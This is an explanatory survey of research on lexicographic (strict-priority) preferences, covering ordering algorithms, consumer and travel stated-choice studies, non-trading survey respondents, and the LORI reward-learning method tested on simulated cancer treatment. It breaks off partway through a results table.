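Now suppose she pressed the wrong button in choice 1. Battery contradicts that choice, price still contradicts choice 2, and camera still contradicts choices 3 and 5. Every attribute has at least one contradiction, so the algorithm stops before placing any. Kohli and Jedidi's version continues by taking the attribute with the fewest contradictions. Battery and price have one each, so her choices no longer show which attribute is her top priority. Whichever of the two comes first, the finished order gets one choice wrong.

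Taking the attribute with the fewest contradictions can also lead to the wrong order. Suppose a record has 13 choices and two attributes. In ten, the chosen phone has more storage and a better camera. In one, it has a better camera but less storage. In the last two, the phones have equal storage and the buyer chooses the one with the worse camera. Storage contradicts one choice and camera contradicts two, so the algorithm puts storage first and makes three errors, while putting camera first would make only two. The two choices of a worse camera are errors under either order, but the algorithm counts them only against putting camera first.

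### How hard is it to find the best order?

When the data contain mistakes, the natural goal is to find the order of attributes that contradicts the fewest choices. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, prove that this is at least as hard as the linear ordering problem, which is to rank election candidates so that the ranking disagrees with as few of the voters' pairwise judgments as possible. Giving each candidate one attribute that no other candidate has turns this into a problem about attributes. An order of the attributes is then also a ranking of the candidates, with the same number of errors, so a fast method for finding the best order of attributes would also solve the linear ordering problem. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case without the time growing explosively with the number of candidates,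 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

An approximate answer is easier to find. If every product has exactly one level of each attribute, a random order of the levels gets half the comparisons right on average, so the best order gets at least half right. Kohli and colleagues contrast this with Schmitt and Martignon's result for a more general problem, in which products can have different numbers of levels. For that problem, no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score unless P = NP.

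This kind of hardness concerns how problems behave as they grow, and a study with five attributes has only 120 possible orders. But many studies need to order individual levels, such as "costs $499" or "flips open", and sixteen of these criteria have about 21 trillion orders. Yee and colleagues avoid checking them all. Suppose battery, price and camera come first in some order, and storage comes fourth. The number of errors that storage adds doesn't depend on the order of the first three, because the same choices remain unsettled either way. A computer can therefore store only the best order for each set of criteria and build larger sets from smaller ones. Sixteen criteria have 65,536 subsets, and an ordinary laptop took 1.85 seconds per person, compared with the 14 years that Yee and colleagues estimate it would have taken to check every order.

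### Laptops

Kohli and Jedidi used their algorithm to study how 69 MBA students ranked laptops in 2001. Each student rated 16 laptops, described on cards, from 1 to 100. Each laptop had one of three prices from $1,999 to $2,895, one of three amounts of memory, one of two processor speeds, one of two hard drives, and a Dell, Compaq or unknown brand. The ratings gave up to 120 pairwise comparisons per student.

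Besides the strict rule, Kohli and Jedidi considered two variants. In one, people treat some levels as equal. Of the 28 students who fit this variant, 22 treated Dell and Compaq as equal but preferred either to an unknown brand. In the other, people rank individual levels instead of whole attributes. One student put every Dell first, then compared the remaining laptops by price, and only then preferred Compaq to an unknown brand. A person can also combine the two variants.

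To decide which rule described each student, Kohli and Jedidi compared a weighted sum with the most flexible lexicographic rule. If the weighted sum got significantly more pairs right, they assigned it to the student. Otherwise, they assigned the simplest lexicographic rule that did about as well as the flexible one. The reasoning is that, with enough data, a weighted sum will beat every lexicographic rule if the student makes trade-offs, but can only match the right lexicographic rule if the student doesn't.

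| Rule assigned | Students | Pairs it ordered correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 23 | 97% |
| Strict lexicographic rule | 14 | 90% |
| Lexicographic, some levels equal | 28 | 94% |
| Lexicographic by levels | 3 | 95% |
| Both variants combined | 1 | 98% |

Two thirds of the students therefore fit some lexicographic rule, but only a fifth fit the strict one. Among the 42 who fit the strict rule or the variant with equal levels, half put brand first and about a quarter put price first. When Kohli and Jedidi left out each card in turn and predicted its place in the ranking, the assigned lexicographic rules and the weighted sum were equally accurate.

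The two-thirds figure depends heavily on treating a lexicographic rule as the default. For the 14 students with the strict rule, the weighted sum got about three percentage points more pairs right on average, a difference that wasn't significant. For the 23 students classed as making trade-offs, the flexible lexicographic rule got about 91% of pairs right, which is no worse than the strict rule did for the 14. The weighted sum was also at a disadvantage, because the program that fitted it wasn't designed to maximize the number of correct pairs, while the lexicographic algorithm was. For some students the lexicographic rule got more pairs right than the weighted sum, which would be impossible if both methods had found their best fit by the same measure.

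Kohli and Jedidi tested their procedure on simulated people, and it assigned the right rule about 90% of the time. Most of its mistakes were to class people who made trade-offs as lexicographic. With five attributes and 24 cards, it did so for 15% of these simulated people when 5% of their answers were wrong, and for 45% when 20% were wrong. It rarely made the opposite mistake. If these rates applied to the real students, the number with lexicographic rules would fall from 46 to about 42 at the lower error rate or 27 at the higher one. These are only rough estimates because each rate comes from 20 simulated people, and the students rated 16 cards, fewer than in any of the simulations. In the hardest cases, with eight attributes and 20% errors, the procedure correctly identified a weighted sum only 35% of the time with 24 cards but every time with 64.

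### Smartphones

Yee and colleagues asked 339 university students to evaluate 32 smartphones with seven features, including brand, carrier, price and size. About half ranked all 32, while the others chose the phones they would consider and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test to clear their memories, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones. The researchers used these rankings to check their predictions.

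Their main rule goes through yes-or-no aspects in order, accepting or rejecting the phones that have each one. For example, someone might reject every phone that costs $499, then prefer those that flip open, then those that cost $99. They compared this rule with two weighted sums, one with unrestricted weights and one in which no aspect could have more than four times the weight of another. They chose the limit of four after simulations in which it separated people who made trade-offs from people with lexicographic rules. They also reanalyzed an older study in which 201 people had rated 16 computers with 13 yes-or-no features.

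| Share of new pairs predicted correctly | Smartphones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic by aspects | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Weighted sum, any weights | 74.3% | 82.7% |
| Weighted sum, ratio of at most four | about 70% | 66.4% |
| Lexicographic by whole features | 65.8% | same as by aspects |

For smartphones, the rule by aspects, which uses no weights, beat the restricted weighted sum for 56% of people and lost for 43%. It also correctly predicted people's favorite from a new set of four phones 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the unrestricted sum.

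It is weaker evidence that people refuse to make trade-offs. A buyer for whom price matters ten times as much as a keyboard doesn't fit the restricted sum either, even if they would give up the keyboard for a large enough discount. The weighted sum predicted choices better when Yee and colleagues raised the limit on the ratio, which they say could mean either strict priorities or just large differences in weight. The unrestricted sum did about as well as the rule by aspects for smartphones and significantly better for computers.

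The rule by whole features is the closest to strict priority, because it finishes with price before moving to brand. On average it did much worse than the unrestricted sum, but it beat the rule by aspects for about a third of people. A rule that can leave price and return to it later can contain a hidden trade-off, as with the checklists that Mandler and colleagues studied.

The rule by aspects also did better among people who ranked all 32 phones, beating the restricted sum for 62% of them, compared with 50% of those who first picked out phones to consider. Ranking all 32 takes more effort, which may push people towards shortcuts. But it also produced 496 pairs per person, compared with an average of 183 in the other task, so the difference may simply come from having more data to fit the rule.

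### Tablets and the randomized algorithm

When there are too many orders to check, Kohli and colleagues use a randomized search to find a good one. They give each level *j* a score *vⱼ*, add a random number to every score, and sort the levels from the highest total to the lowest. They then count how many choices this order predicts correctly. They repeat the process 1,000 times and keep the order that predicts the most choices correctly.

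The search works better if the scores already favor levels that seem important. For each comparison, only the levels that one product has and the other lacks can affect the choice. If the random numbers come from what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability that the sorted order predicts the choice correctly is

(sum of *e*^*vⱼ* over levels only the chosen product has) ÷ (sum of *e*^*vⱼ* over levels only one of the two has).

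Suppose the chosen tablet has two levels that the rejected one lacks, with *e*^*vⱼ* values of 6 and 1, and the rejected tablet has two levels that the chosen one lacks, with values of 2 and 1. The order then ranks the chosen tablet higher with probability 7/10. Kohli and colleagues pick the scores that maximize the product of these probabilities over all the choices.

This problem isn't always convex when products differ on several attributes, although they describe it as convex. If the rejected tablet's two levels both score 0, the probability is 0.79 when the chosen tablet's levels score either 2 and −2, or −2 and 2, but it is only 0.5 at the midpoint, where they both score 0. A computer can always find the best scores quickly in a convex problem, but here it could settle on worse ones. This does little harm in practice, because the algorithm checks every order it draws against the actual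 choices.

In a test of the method, 137 people who were interested in buying a tablet each chose one of three tablets 15 times, which gave 30 comparisons per person. On choices that weren't used to fit the methods, the randomized algorithm was right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the elimination algorithm and 76% for a weighted sum that pooled information across people. The randomized algorithm also fitted all 30 comparisons for 39% of people, but a perfect fit was easier to achieve because it could arrange about 20 criteria in any order.

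Such a rule can contain trade-offs. The best single order it found for all 137 people began with prices of at most $169, $199 and $299, then being an iPad, then three criteria for storage and memory, and only then a price of at most $399. Someone who followed it would choose a $499 iPad over a $399 Galaxy, but would give up the same iPad for a $299 Galaxy, which saves $200 instead of $100.

### When the order depends on earlier values

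All these methods look for one order that applies to every product, but in a lexicographic preference tree, the next attribute can depend on the value of the previous one. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveler whose top priority is to leave now instead of next month. If she leaves next month, her second priority is to go by car instead of by plane, and her third is which of three cities she visits. If she leaves now, she ranks city and transport together, as six combinations. She would rather drive to city 2 than fly to city 1, but she would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3.

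To compare two trips, we start at the top of the tree and follow the branch for their shared values until we reach a node where they differ. Every attribute appears exactly once on each branch. If the traveler leaves now, she trades off city against transport, because both are in the same node. A tree with all its attributes in a single node could represent any strict ranking, so a tree is more informative about priorities when its nodes are smaller.

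Online shops often know what people bought but not what they rejected. Fargier and colleagues study how to learn from such records, assuming that all buyers share one ranking and that higher-ranked products sell more often. The learner looks for the tree that gives the products in the sales record the best average rank. For an ordinary lexicographic order, in which every branch uses the same sequence of single attributes, they prove that the learner can find the best tree in polynomial time, whereas the same task is NP-hard with pairwise comparisons.

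Suppose cars come with three yes-or-no options. Of the buyers, 90% take air conditioning, 80% take white paint and 60% take a diesel engine. A car that lacks the popular value of an attribute falls four places in the ranking of the eight possible cars if that attribute comes first, two if it comes second and one if it comes third. With air conditioning first and diesel last, the average car bought is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 places below the top. In the reverse order, it is 2.1 places below. To find the best order, the learner only has to sort the attributes by how often buyers take the popular value.

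Buyers may mostly take air conditioning because it is cheap, and would give it up at once for a diesel engine. In that case, the method would rank air conditioning too high, because it treats a feature that most buyers choose as one that matters most to them. This inference rests mostly on the assumption that sales follow a single shared ranking. A choice between two particular cars would directly test which feature buyers put first.

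Fargier and colleagues give an upper limit on how many sales the learner needs to get close to the true ranking with high probability. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, and going from 10 attributes to 100 doubles that logarithm. The limit can grow this slowly because they measure error by how far products are from their proper rank, as a share of the catalogue. With yes-or-no attributes, everything below the fifth level of a tree can move a product by at most 1/32 of the catalogue. The learner can therefore do well by this measure and still have the lower priorities completely wrong.

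Other methods combine several trees. *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes* (2016) aggregates the rankings of the individual trees into one. Even if every tree is strictly lexicographic, the combined ranking need not be. For example, if three trees each put a different attribute first and the majority decides, a product can win by being better on two of the three attributes.

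### What a good fit is worth

Large enough weights can reproduce any strict order over finitely many levels, so a lexicographic rule can never fit a set of choices better than the best weighted sum.

A lexicographic rule can still predict new choices better than a weighted sum, as it did for tablets. A more flexible model is more likely to fit a person's mistakes as though they were preferences. When Kohli and colleagues fitted a weighted sum separately to each person's 30 comparisons, it got almost all of them right but only 76% of new ones. The lexicographic rule may predict better because people follow it, or just because 30 comparisons are too few to estimate so many weights.

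Someone who makes trade-offs can also look almost perfectly lexicographic. The shopper described earlier gives weights of 5, 4 and 3 to three yes-or-no attributes, which allow eight possible products and 28 pairs. Strict priority in the order of her weights predicts her choice in 27 of the pairs, or 96%. The exception is the pair in which one product has only the first attribute and the other has only the second and third. If the data contain a few mistakes, nobody could tell this one choice from a slip. Such a pair may not even appear in studies like the laptop experiment, where the 16 cards covered only a fraction of the 108 possible laptops.

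The weights fitted to a person's choices don't reliably reveal her order of priorities either. When Kohli and Jedidi simulated people who followed a lexicographic rule without mistakes, their program for fitting weighted sums identified the top attribute and gave all the others a weight of zero. Similarly, Alice concluded that the rice-first consumer didn't care about tea.

A researcher could learn more by repeating the most revealing comparisons than by adding random pairs. The researcher could offer a shopper one product slightly better on the supposed top attribute and another as good as possible on everything else. If the shopper chooses the second product several times in a row, it is very unlikely that she gives that attribute strict priority. If she always chooses the first, the attribute outweighs all the others over the levels in the study, but she might still choose the second at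 a price much lower than any in the study.

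## Survey respondents who never give up one attribute for another

Transport planners need to know how much people would pay to save time, so they can weigh the benefits of a new road or tram line against its cost. Real trips are poor evidence, because the faster ones usually cost more and the planner often doesn't know what other trips a person could have taken. Many planners therefore use stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips. Environmental economists use the same method for policies such as cleaning up rivers. In most of these surveys, some respondents always choose the option that is best on the same attribute.

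Suppose a traveler would pay up to €20 to save an hour. An interviewer repeatedly asks her to choose between a slower trip and a faster, more expensive one. In one question, the faster trip saves 12 minutes and costs €2 more, or €10 per hour saved. She takes it, since 12 minutes are worth €4 to her. If the price never rises above €10 per hour, she always chooses the faster trip, just as someone who puts time strictly first would.

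### Bounds on the value of time

The table shows how three travelers would answer five questions. The first four make up the original survey.

| Question | Time saved | Extra cost | Price per hour | Values an hour at €7 | Values an hour at €20 | Puts time strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | €1.50 | €3 | faster | faster | faster |
| 2 | 20 min | €2 | €6 | faster | faster | faster |
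| 3 | 15 min | €2 | €8 | slower | faster | faster |
| 4 | 12 min | €2 | €10 | slower | faster | faster |
| 5 | 15 min | €6 | €24 | slower | slower | faster |

Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) explain in *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* how to turn such answers into bounds. A person's value of an hour is at least the highest price she accepts and at most the lowest price she refuses. After four questions, we know that the first traveler values an hour at between €6 and €8. The second has refused nothing, so we know only that she values an hour at €10 or more. Someone who always takes the cheaper trip gives us only an upper limit, here €3.

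The same reasoning applies to any two attributes. Suppose a person ranks options by *w* × *x* + *y*, where *x* is the attribute she seems to favor. If she gives up Δ*y* to gain Δ*x*, then *w* must be at least Δ*y*/Δ*x*. If she makes every such trade in the survey, the largest Δ*y*/Δ*x* is the lower limit on *w*, and there is no upper limit, as with the courier firm's weight on safety.

A refusal is much more informative than a purchase, because a single refusal can rule out strict priority for time, while no number of purchases can establish it. Someone who puts time strictly first takes the faster trip at any price, so the second traveler's refusal in question 5 shows that she doesn't, however many faster trips she bought before.

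The refusal has to be clear. If the faster trip saved only a minute, she might consider the difference too small to matter and treat the two times as tied. She might also have pressed the wrong button. Someone who puts time strictly first but makes a mistake on one question in ten has a 57% chance of choosing a slower trip at least once in eight questions. If the interviewer asked question 5 three times, the chance that such a person would refuse the faster trip every time is only one in a thousand.

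### How common these answers are

Hess and colleagues analyzed surveys from Denmark, England and Australia. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) analyzed three Norwegian internet surveys, in which people answered several blocks of six or nine questions.

| Survey | Share who always took the option that was best on one attribute |
|---|---|
| Denmark, 2,197 travelers | 16% cheapest, 6% fastest |
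| Norway, car commuters | 21–24% per block, mostly fastest |
| Oslo, public transport | 26–33% per block, mostly cheapest |
| Tønsberg, bus passengers | 22–30% per block, mostly cheapest or no change of bus |
| Tønsberg, car drivers | 41%, almost all lowest parking fee |
| Australia, first study | lowest toll: 12% of commuters, 22% of others |
| Australia, second study | lowest toll: 41% of commuters, 48% of others |

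Random answering can't explain these figures. Most of the Danish travelers answered eight usable questions, and someone tossing a coin would have a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the faster trip all eight times. The Australian figures are harder to interpret. Each question had three options described by five or six attributes, and two options could tie for the lowest toll, so a person who always chose the lowest toll may still have been trading off the other attributes against each other.

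Far fewer people kept to one attribute throughout. Among the Norwegian car commuters, between 17% and 22% always took the fastest trip within a given block, but only 8.3% did so in all three blocks. In Oslo, 5.8% took the cheapest trip in all three. Someone with a strict priority would have followed it in every block unless she made a mistake. The Norwegian respondents could answer "definitely" or "probably", and someone who put price strictly first would have had no reason to answer "probably". When Killi and colleagues counted only "definitely" answers, the share in Oslo who always took the cheapest trip within a block fell from 26–33% to 9–18%.

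Each question in the Danish survey was about as simple as possible, offering two trips that differed only in time and cost. Yet about two thirds of the people who sometimes took the faster trip and sometimes the cheaper one contradicted themselves. They refused to save time at one price, then paid a higher price for it in another question. Someone who always takes the faster trip can't contradict herself in this way, so her consistency is no evidence that she considered the questions more carefully than the others did.

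### Ranges that are too narrow

Killi and colleagues think that most of these people would trade if the survey offered them enough. Economists say such people have steep indifference curves, meaning they need a large amount of one attribute to make up for a small loss of another.

How the Norwegian researchers set prices supports this explanation. They asked about each person's usual trip and set most attributes at the usual level, 25% above it or 25% below it. For a commuter whose trip costs €2 and takes 30 minutes, prices differ by at most €1, and times that differ do so by at least 7.5 minutes, so she never has to pay more than €8 per hour saved. If she values an hour at €20, she should take the faster trip every time, unless it is much worse on a third attribute.

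Widening both ranges equally would have left the maximum price at €8 per hour. With levels 50% above and below the usual trip, for example, the largest price difference is €2 and the smallest time saving is 15 minutes. In the car commuters' third block, the researchers narrowed both ranges to 10%, which also leaves the maximum at €8. The share who always took the fastest trip barely changed, from 19% to 17%. To reach higher prices per hour, a researcher has to vary the cost by a larger percentage than the time. Killi and colleagues suggest replacing percentages with fixed steps for people whose usual trip is cheap or short.

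The surveys also contained questions that help to explain people's answers:

- Before the choices, the researchers asked how important the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute was. Of the car commuters' lexicographic answers, 77% came from people who had called the difference on that attribute "very important", compared with 42% for people who traded. For travel time, the figure was 86–87% with the wide range and 66% with the narrow one.
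- After the third block, they asked how many attributes had been decisive. Only 36% of the car commuters who had answered lexicographically named just one, compared with 12% of the others. In Oslo it was 10%, compared with 6.5%.
- People who named just one attribute then explained why. Between 55% and 86% said that the other attributes mattered little to them, and only a small fraction said that they had wanted to make the task easier.

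The answers about importance suggest that people cared about the attribute they kept choosing, but so would someone with a strict priority. The second set of answers is better evidence against strict priority, because most people who answered lexicographically said that several attributes had been decisive. Someone who puts time first considers price only when two trips take equally long, so she should usually name time alone.

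Richer people were more likely to take the fastest trip every time, and on public transport poorer people were more likely to always take the cheapest. We would expect this if people were trading time against money, but also if, to save effort, they looked only at the attribute that mattered most to them.

Researchers can test whether a survey's range of trade-offs was too narrow by asking the person to give up more and more until they refuse. Cairns and van der Pol (2004) studied this kind of follow-up in health surveys in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, and noted that people who seem unwilling to trade may not have seen the right trade-offs. According to Killi and colleagues, several studies suggest that more people trade when researchers offer them more in return.

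Hess and colleagues warn that very large incentives make a survey less realistic, which may change people's answers. At some point a traveler also can't afford the next offer, so we can't infer her priorities from her refusal.

### Shortcuts and protests

A respondent who is bored or confused may look at one attribute and ignore the rest. She might value an hour at €7 and still take the faster trip at €24 because she never looked at the price. Raising the price doesn't distinguish her from a respondent with a strict priority, but simplifying the questions might. If she starts trading one attribute for another when there are fewer to read, she was probably using a shortcut.

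Killi and colleagues checked for signs of tiredness, but lexicographic answers didn't become more common towards the end. In Oslo, the share who always took the cheapest trip fell from 24% in the first block to 14% in the second. Some people may have used a shortcut until they got used to the task, but the attributes also changed between blocks. Killi and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would have required giving separate groups of people different ranges and different numbers of options.

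Repeating a question catches some careless respondents but not all. In 1994, researchers in South Yorkshire asked 296 people to choose between the car or bus they already used and a planned tram. The last two of the twelve questions repeated earlier ones. 14% of people changed their answer to the first repeated question, and 5% changed their answer to the second. But someone who had stopped reading and chose "car" every time would have passed both tests.

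Of the 99 car users in that survey, 46 chose the car every time. Hess and colleagues call it non-trading when a respondent always chooses the same option, whatever its attributes. Some of these people may have liked driving. But many respondents said noise from building the tramway had disturbed them, so some may have chosen the car to protest against the tram.

Protests are a particular problem with tolls. A driver who objects to tolls on principle, or who hopes to stop the government from introducing them, may refuse every tolled road however much time it saves, and so appear to put cost strictly first. One check is whether she will pay the same amount in another form. The Australian surveys listed tolls and running costs separately. In the first study, 28 of 243 commuters always chose the option with the lowest toll, but none always chose the one with the lowest running cost. This suggests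 that some people objected to tolls as such, although ties also made it easier to choose the lowest toll every time.

Hess and colleagues tried to allow for such objections by adding a fixed penalty for any road with a toll. With the penalty, the toll that commuters seemed willing to pay to save an hour of driving in free-flowing traffic rose from 9.57 to 16.90 Australian dollars in the second study but fell slightly in the first, so the penalty may not have captured the same thing in both. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot tell strong preferences, shortcuts and protests apart unless they ask people afterwards how they answered.

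### Wildlife, rivers and money

Strict priorities seem more plausible for the environment than for commuting, since a person may believe that no amount of money makes up for losing a species. *Investigating individual motives for environmental action* (Spash, 1998) argues that economists have had to explain apparently irrational choices and contradictory statements that don't fit their abstract model of behaviour.

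*Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, 2006) describes a survey of 600 Irish adults about the countryside. Each respondent repeatedly chose between two policies and no action. Each policy offered a lot of action, some action or none on each of wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows, and pastures. Edited photographs showed the results, and each policy would cost the respondent between €15 and €80 a year in taxes.

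Of the 600 people, 36 always chose the no-action option. Interviewers asked the other 564 which attributes they had considered. About a fifth named only one, most often rivers and lakes, while 64% named all five. People left out cost more often than any other attribute (173 of the 564).

Campbell and colleagues treat these people as having lexicographic preferences. But ignoring cost is different from ranking it second, and someone who would pay €300 for clean rivers has little reason to consider cost in a survey where the highest cost is €80. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that people saw the rivers and lakes as a sign of the overall state of the countryside. Someone who looked only at the rivers may therefore have cared about the wildlife too.

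When a respondent ignores cost, it is also hard to calculate what she would pay for an improvement. Analysts usually divide the weight she gives the improvement by the weight she gives money. If her weight on money is zero, the result is not finite. If it is close to zero, the result can be enormous, and a small error in the weight changes it a lot.

Real payments offer a better test. In *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006) note that up to a quarter of respondents in earlier studies seemed to put biodiversity strictly before money. They compared people's attitudes with what they said they would pay and what they actually paid. Very few people both consistently gave biodiversity a high priority and clearly refused to trade it for other goods. Those few were willing to pay more than the comparison group, both hypothetically and in reality. Veisten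 and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with people giving up biodiversity only for a large amount of other goods, and that strict priorities are probably rarer than earlier studies suggested.

Someone who puts biodiversity before all private spending should give everything she can, not just a somewhat larger payment. If she first sets aside enough to meet her basic needs, she should give everything above that amount. A researcher who knew people's incomes could check this directly.

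### Why deleting these respondents biases the estimates

Analysts sometimes exclude respondents who never trade one attribute for another, because standard models assume that everyone does. Hess and colleagues show how much excluding them changes the Danish results.

| Travelers included | Number | Estimated value of an hour (Danish kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.92 |
| All except those who always took the cheapest trip | 1,848 | 56.12 |
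| All except those who always took the fastest trip | 2,072 | 28.32 |
| All except both groups | 1,723 | 44.20 |

The highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest because the analyst is removing people according to how they value time, which is what she wants to measure. Suppose five travelers value an hour at €2, €5, €7, €9 and €20, an average of €8.60, and they answer the first four questions in the earlier table. The first traveler always takes the cheaper trip and the last always takes the faster one. Removing only the last lowers the average to €5.75, and removing only the first raises it to €10.25. Removing both gives €7, since the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

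Hess and colleagues see some reason to delete such people from the Danish data, because the model fitted the remaining answers better and the social make-up of the sample hardly changed. Neither reason is very convincing. A model often fits better once the analyst removes the people whose answers it fits badly, and a sample can keep the same mix of ages and incomes while losing everyone who places a high value on time. Hess and colleagues also warn that aggressive deletion can discard valid answers and bias the results.

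Keeping every respondent can also bias the estimate. According to Killi and colleagues, the estimated value of an attribute will be too high if people focused on it as a shortcut, and may be too low if they always chose it because the range was narrow. It would be best to delete only the answers that don't reflect real preferences, but Hess and colleagues describe the available methods for identifying them as rudimentary.

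An analyst who believes that a traveler answered sincerely can keep the traveler in the data and record her value as "€10 or more". The analyst can then still tell that the middle of the five travelers values an hour at between €6 and €8, but can't determine the average without assuming how high the last traveler's value is. If the last traveler valued an hour at €100 instead of €20, she would give the same answers, but the average would rise from €8.60 to €24.60.

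## Simulated cancer treatment: learning the objectives and their order together

The methods described so far start with a list of known attributes, such as price and battery life, and infer the order in which a person ranks them. A doctor comparing two courses of chemotherapy has no such list. She sees weeks of doses, tumour measurements and blood tests, and may not be able to say how she weighs them. Hüyük and colleagues designed Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI) to learn the objectives and their order together from pairwise comparisons. They tested it on simulated cancer patients and applied it to US liver transplant records.

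The researcher chooses which measurements the rewards can use and the form of each reward, such as a weighted sum of tumour volume and white blood cell count. LORI then finds the weights for each reward. The highest-priority reward might depend mostly on white blood cell count, mostly on tumour volume, or on a mixture of the two.

### Better, worse or tied

Most methods that learn a reward from comparisons use the logistic choice rule, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*x*) is the reward of option *x*, the probability that the agent picks *x* over *y* is

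*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))).

The number *α* controls how consistent the agent is. If it is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the higher reward.

LORI applies a modified version of this rule to each reward in turn. Let *d* be the advantage of *x* over *y* on one reward, and let *ε* be the threshold for that reward. Then *x* can be better, worse or tied:

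- better with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*d* − *ε*)))
- worse with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(−*d* − *ε*)))
- tied with whatever probability is left.

In the cancer simulation, every threshold is 0.1 and *α* is about 22, which gives these probabilities:

| Advantage of *x* | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | under 1% |
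| 0.3 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

Lower rewards matter only when all the higher ones tie, so the probability that the agent picks *x* is

better₁ + tied₁ × better₂ + tied₁ × tied₂ × better₃ + ...

Suppose two treatments, *x* and *y*, are equal on the first reward, and *x* is 0.3 better on the second. The agent picks *x* with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 89%. She picks *y* about 10% of the time, because she sometimes wrongly sees *y* as better on the first reward. About 1% of the time, she treats both rewards as tied, and the formula doesn't determine her choice.

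If the first threshold were zero, the probabilities of better and worse would add up to 1, so there would be no ties and the second reward would never matter. With a single reward and no threshold, LORI is just the logistic rule. To approach the strict lexicographic ordering, *α* must become very large and *ε* very small while their product also becomes large. If the product stayed at 1, the agent would see a difference between two equal options more than half the time.

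### Fitting the model

LORI searches for the rewards and thresholds that make the expert's actual answers most probable. It multiplies the probabilities of all her answers and adjusts the parameters in small steps to increase the product, using a standard procedure called gradient descent. Hüyük and colleagues fix *α* at 1 during fitting because scaling the rewards and thresholds has the same effect as changing it. Both rewards start with the same form, so the search covers both possible orders, and the order of the objectives doesn't have to be specified in advance.

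The published formula wrongly leaves out the cases where the expert treats every reward as tied, even though she must still choose an option. Raising the threshold on the last reward therefore lowers the probability the formula gives to both options, which worsens the fit whichever one she chose. Taken literally, the procedure should always push the last threshold towards zero, even if the expert does ignore small differences. Splitting the undecided cases evenly between the two options could correct this. Hüyük and colleagues do so when they generate their simulated answers, but not in the formula they give for fitting.

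The researcher also has to decide how many rewards to fit. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough, because few comparisons reach the low-ranked ones. If each reward tied half the time, only one comparison in 512 would reach the tenth, or about 20 in 10,000. They tested this by simulating an agent with ten rewards and fitting models with one to ten rewards to 10,000 of its comparisons. The error fell sharply up to three rewards and more slowly up to seven, then stopped falling. The agent did use the last three rewards, but they affected its choices less than the noise did.

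The model that predicts best can therefore have fewer rewards than the agent has. It can also have more if the researcher has chosen the wrong form for the rewards, since two simple rewards may approximate one complicated one.

### A cycle among three options

Because LORI has thresholds, it can represent an agent whose preferences form a cycle, like those in Tversky's experiment. Hüyük and colleagues use such a cycle to show that two rewards can represent preferences that a single reward can't. Their example has three options, scored on two rewards as A (−0.6, 2), B (0, 0) and C (0.6, −2). The threshold and *α* are both 1 for each reward.

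A is 0.6 worse than B on the first reward, a gap smaller than the threshold. Under the formulas, A is better on that reward with probability 0.168, worse with probability 0.401 and tied with probability 0.431. A is 2 better on the second reward, so if the first is tied, the agent picks A with probability 0.731. The overall probability that the agent picks A is 0.168 + 0.431 × 0.731 = 0.483. The table gives the results for all three pairs.

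| Comparison | First option wins | Second option wins | Undecided | First option wins if undecided cases are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.483 | 0.422 | 0.095 | 0.531 |
| B or C | 0.483 | 0.422 | 0.095 | 0.531 |
| C or A | 0.552 | 0.434 | 0.014 | 0.559 |

Hüyük and colleagues state that the first option wins with a probability above 0.5 in every row, but their formula gives this result only for C against A. In the other two rows, the first option is more likely to win than the second, but its probability exceeds 0.5 only if we assign the undecided cases to the two options, for example by splitting them evenly. With that correction the example works, because the agent usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no single reward can produce this pattern under the logistic rule, with or without a threshold.

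### The simulated patients

The simulation tracks each patient's tumour volume and white blood cell count over 20 steps. The volume starts at about 30 and the count at 8. At each step, the doctor decides whether to give a dose of the treatment. A dose removes 15% of the tumour but also 40% of the white blood cells, so the first dose reduces the count from 8 to about 4.8. Without treatment, the count slowly recovers towards 8 and the tumour grows by about 1% per step. Both numbers also have some random variation.

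The simulated expert has two objectives. The first is to raise the patient's average white blood cell count, though increases above 5 bring no further benefit. The second is to keep the average tumour volume as small as possible. The doctors who treat the patients follow the best policy half the time and decide at random the other half.

Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 treatment records in this way and had the simulated expert compare 1,000 pairs of them. They used LORI to fit two rewards to the expert's answers, and a method called T-REX to fit one. They also used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the doctors' decisions. They ran the whole experiment five times.

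Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX sums the learned reward over all the states in a demonstration and applies the logistic rule to the totals, so demonstrations the expert ranks higher tend to get higher totals. On Atari games, agents trained on this reward often did much better than the demonstrators. The method is still in use. *TROFI* (2025), for example, ranks some of the recordings in a dataset, learns a reward from them with T-REX, and labels the rest with that reward.

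The three methods then had to predict the expert's answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

| Method | Correct predictions | Typical error in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 0.323 ± 0.005 |
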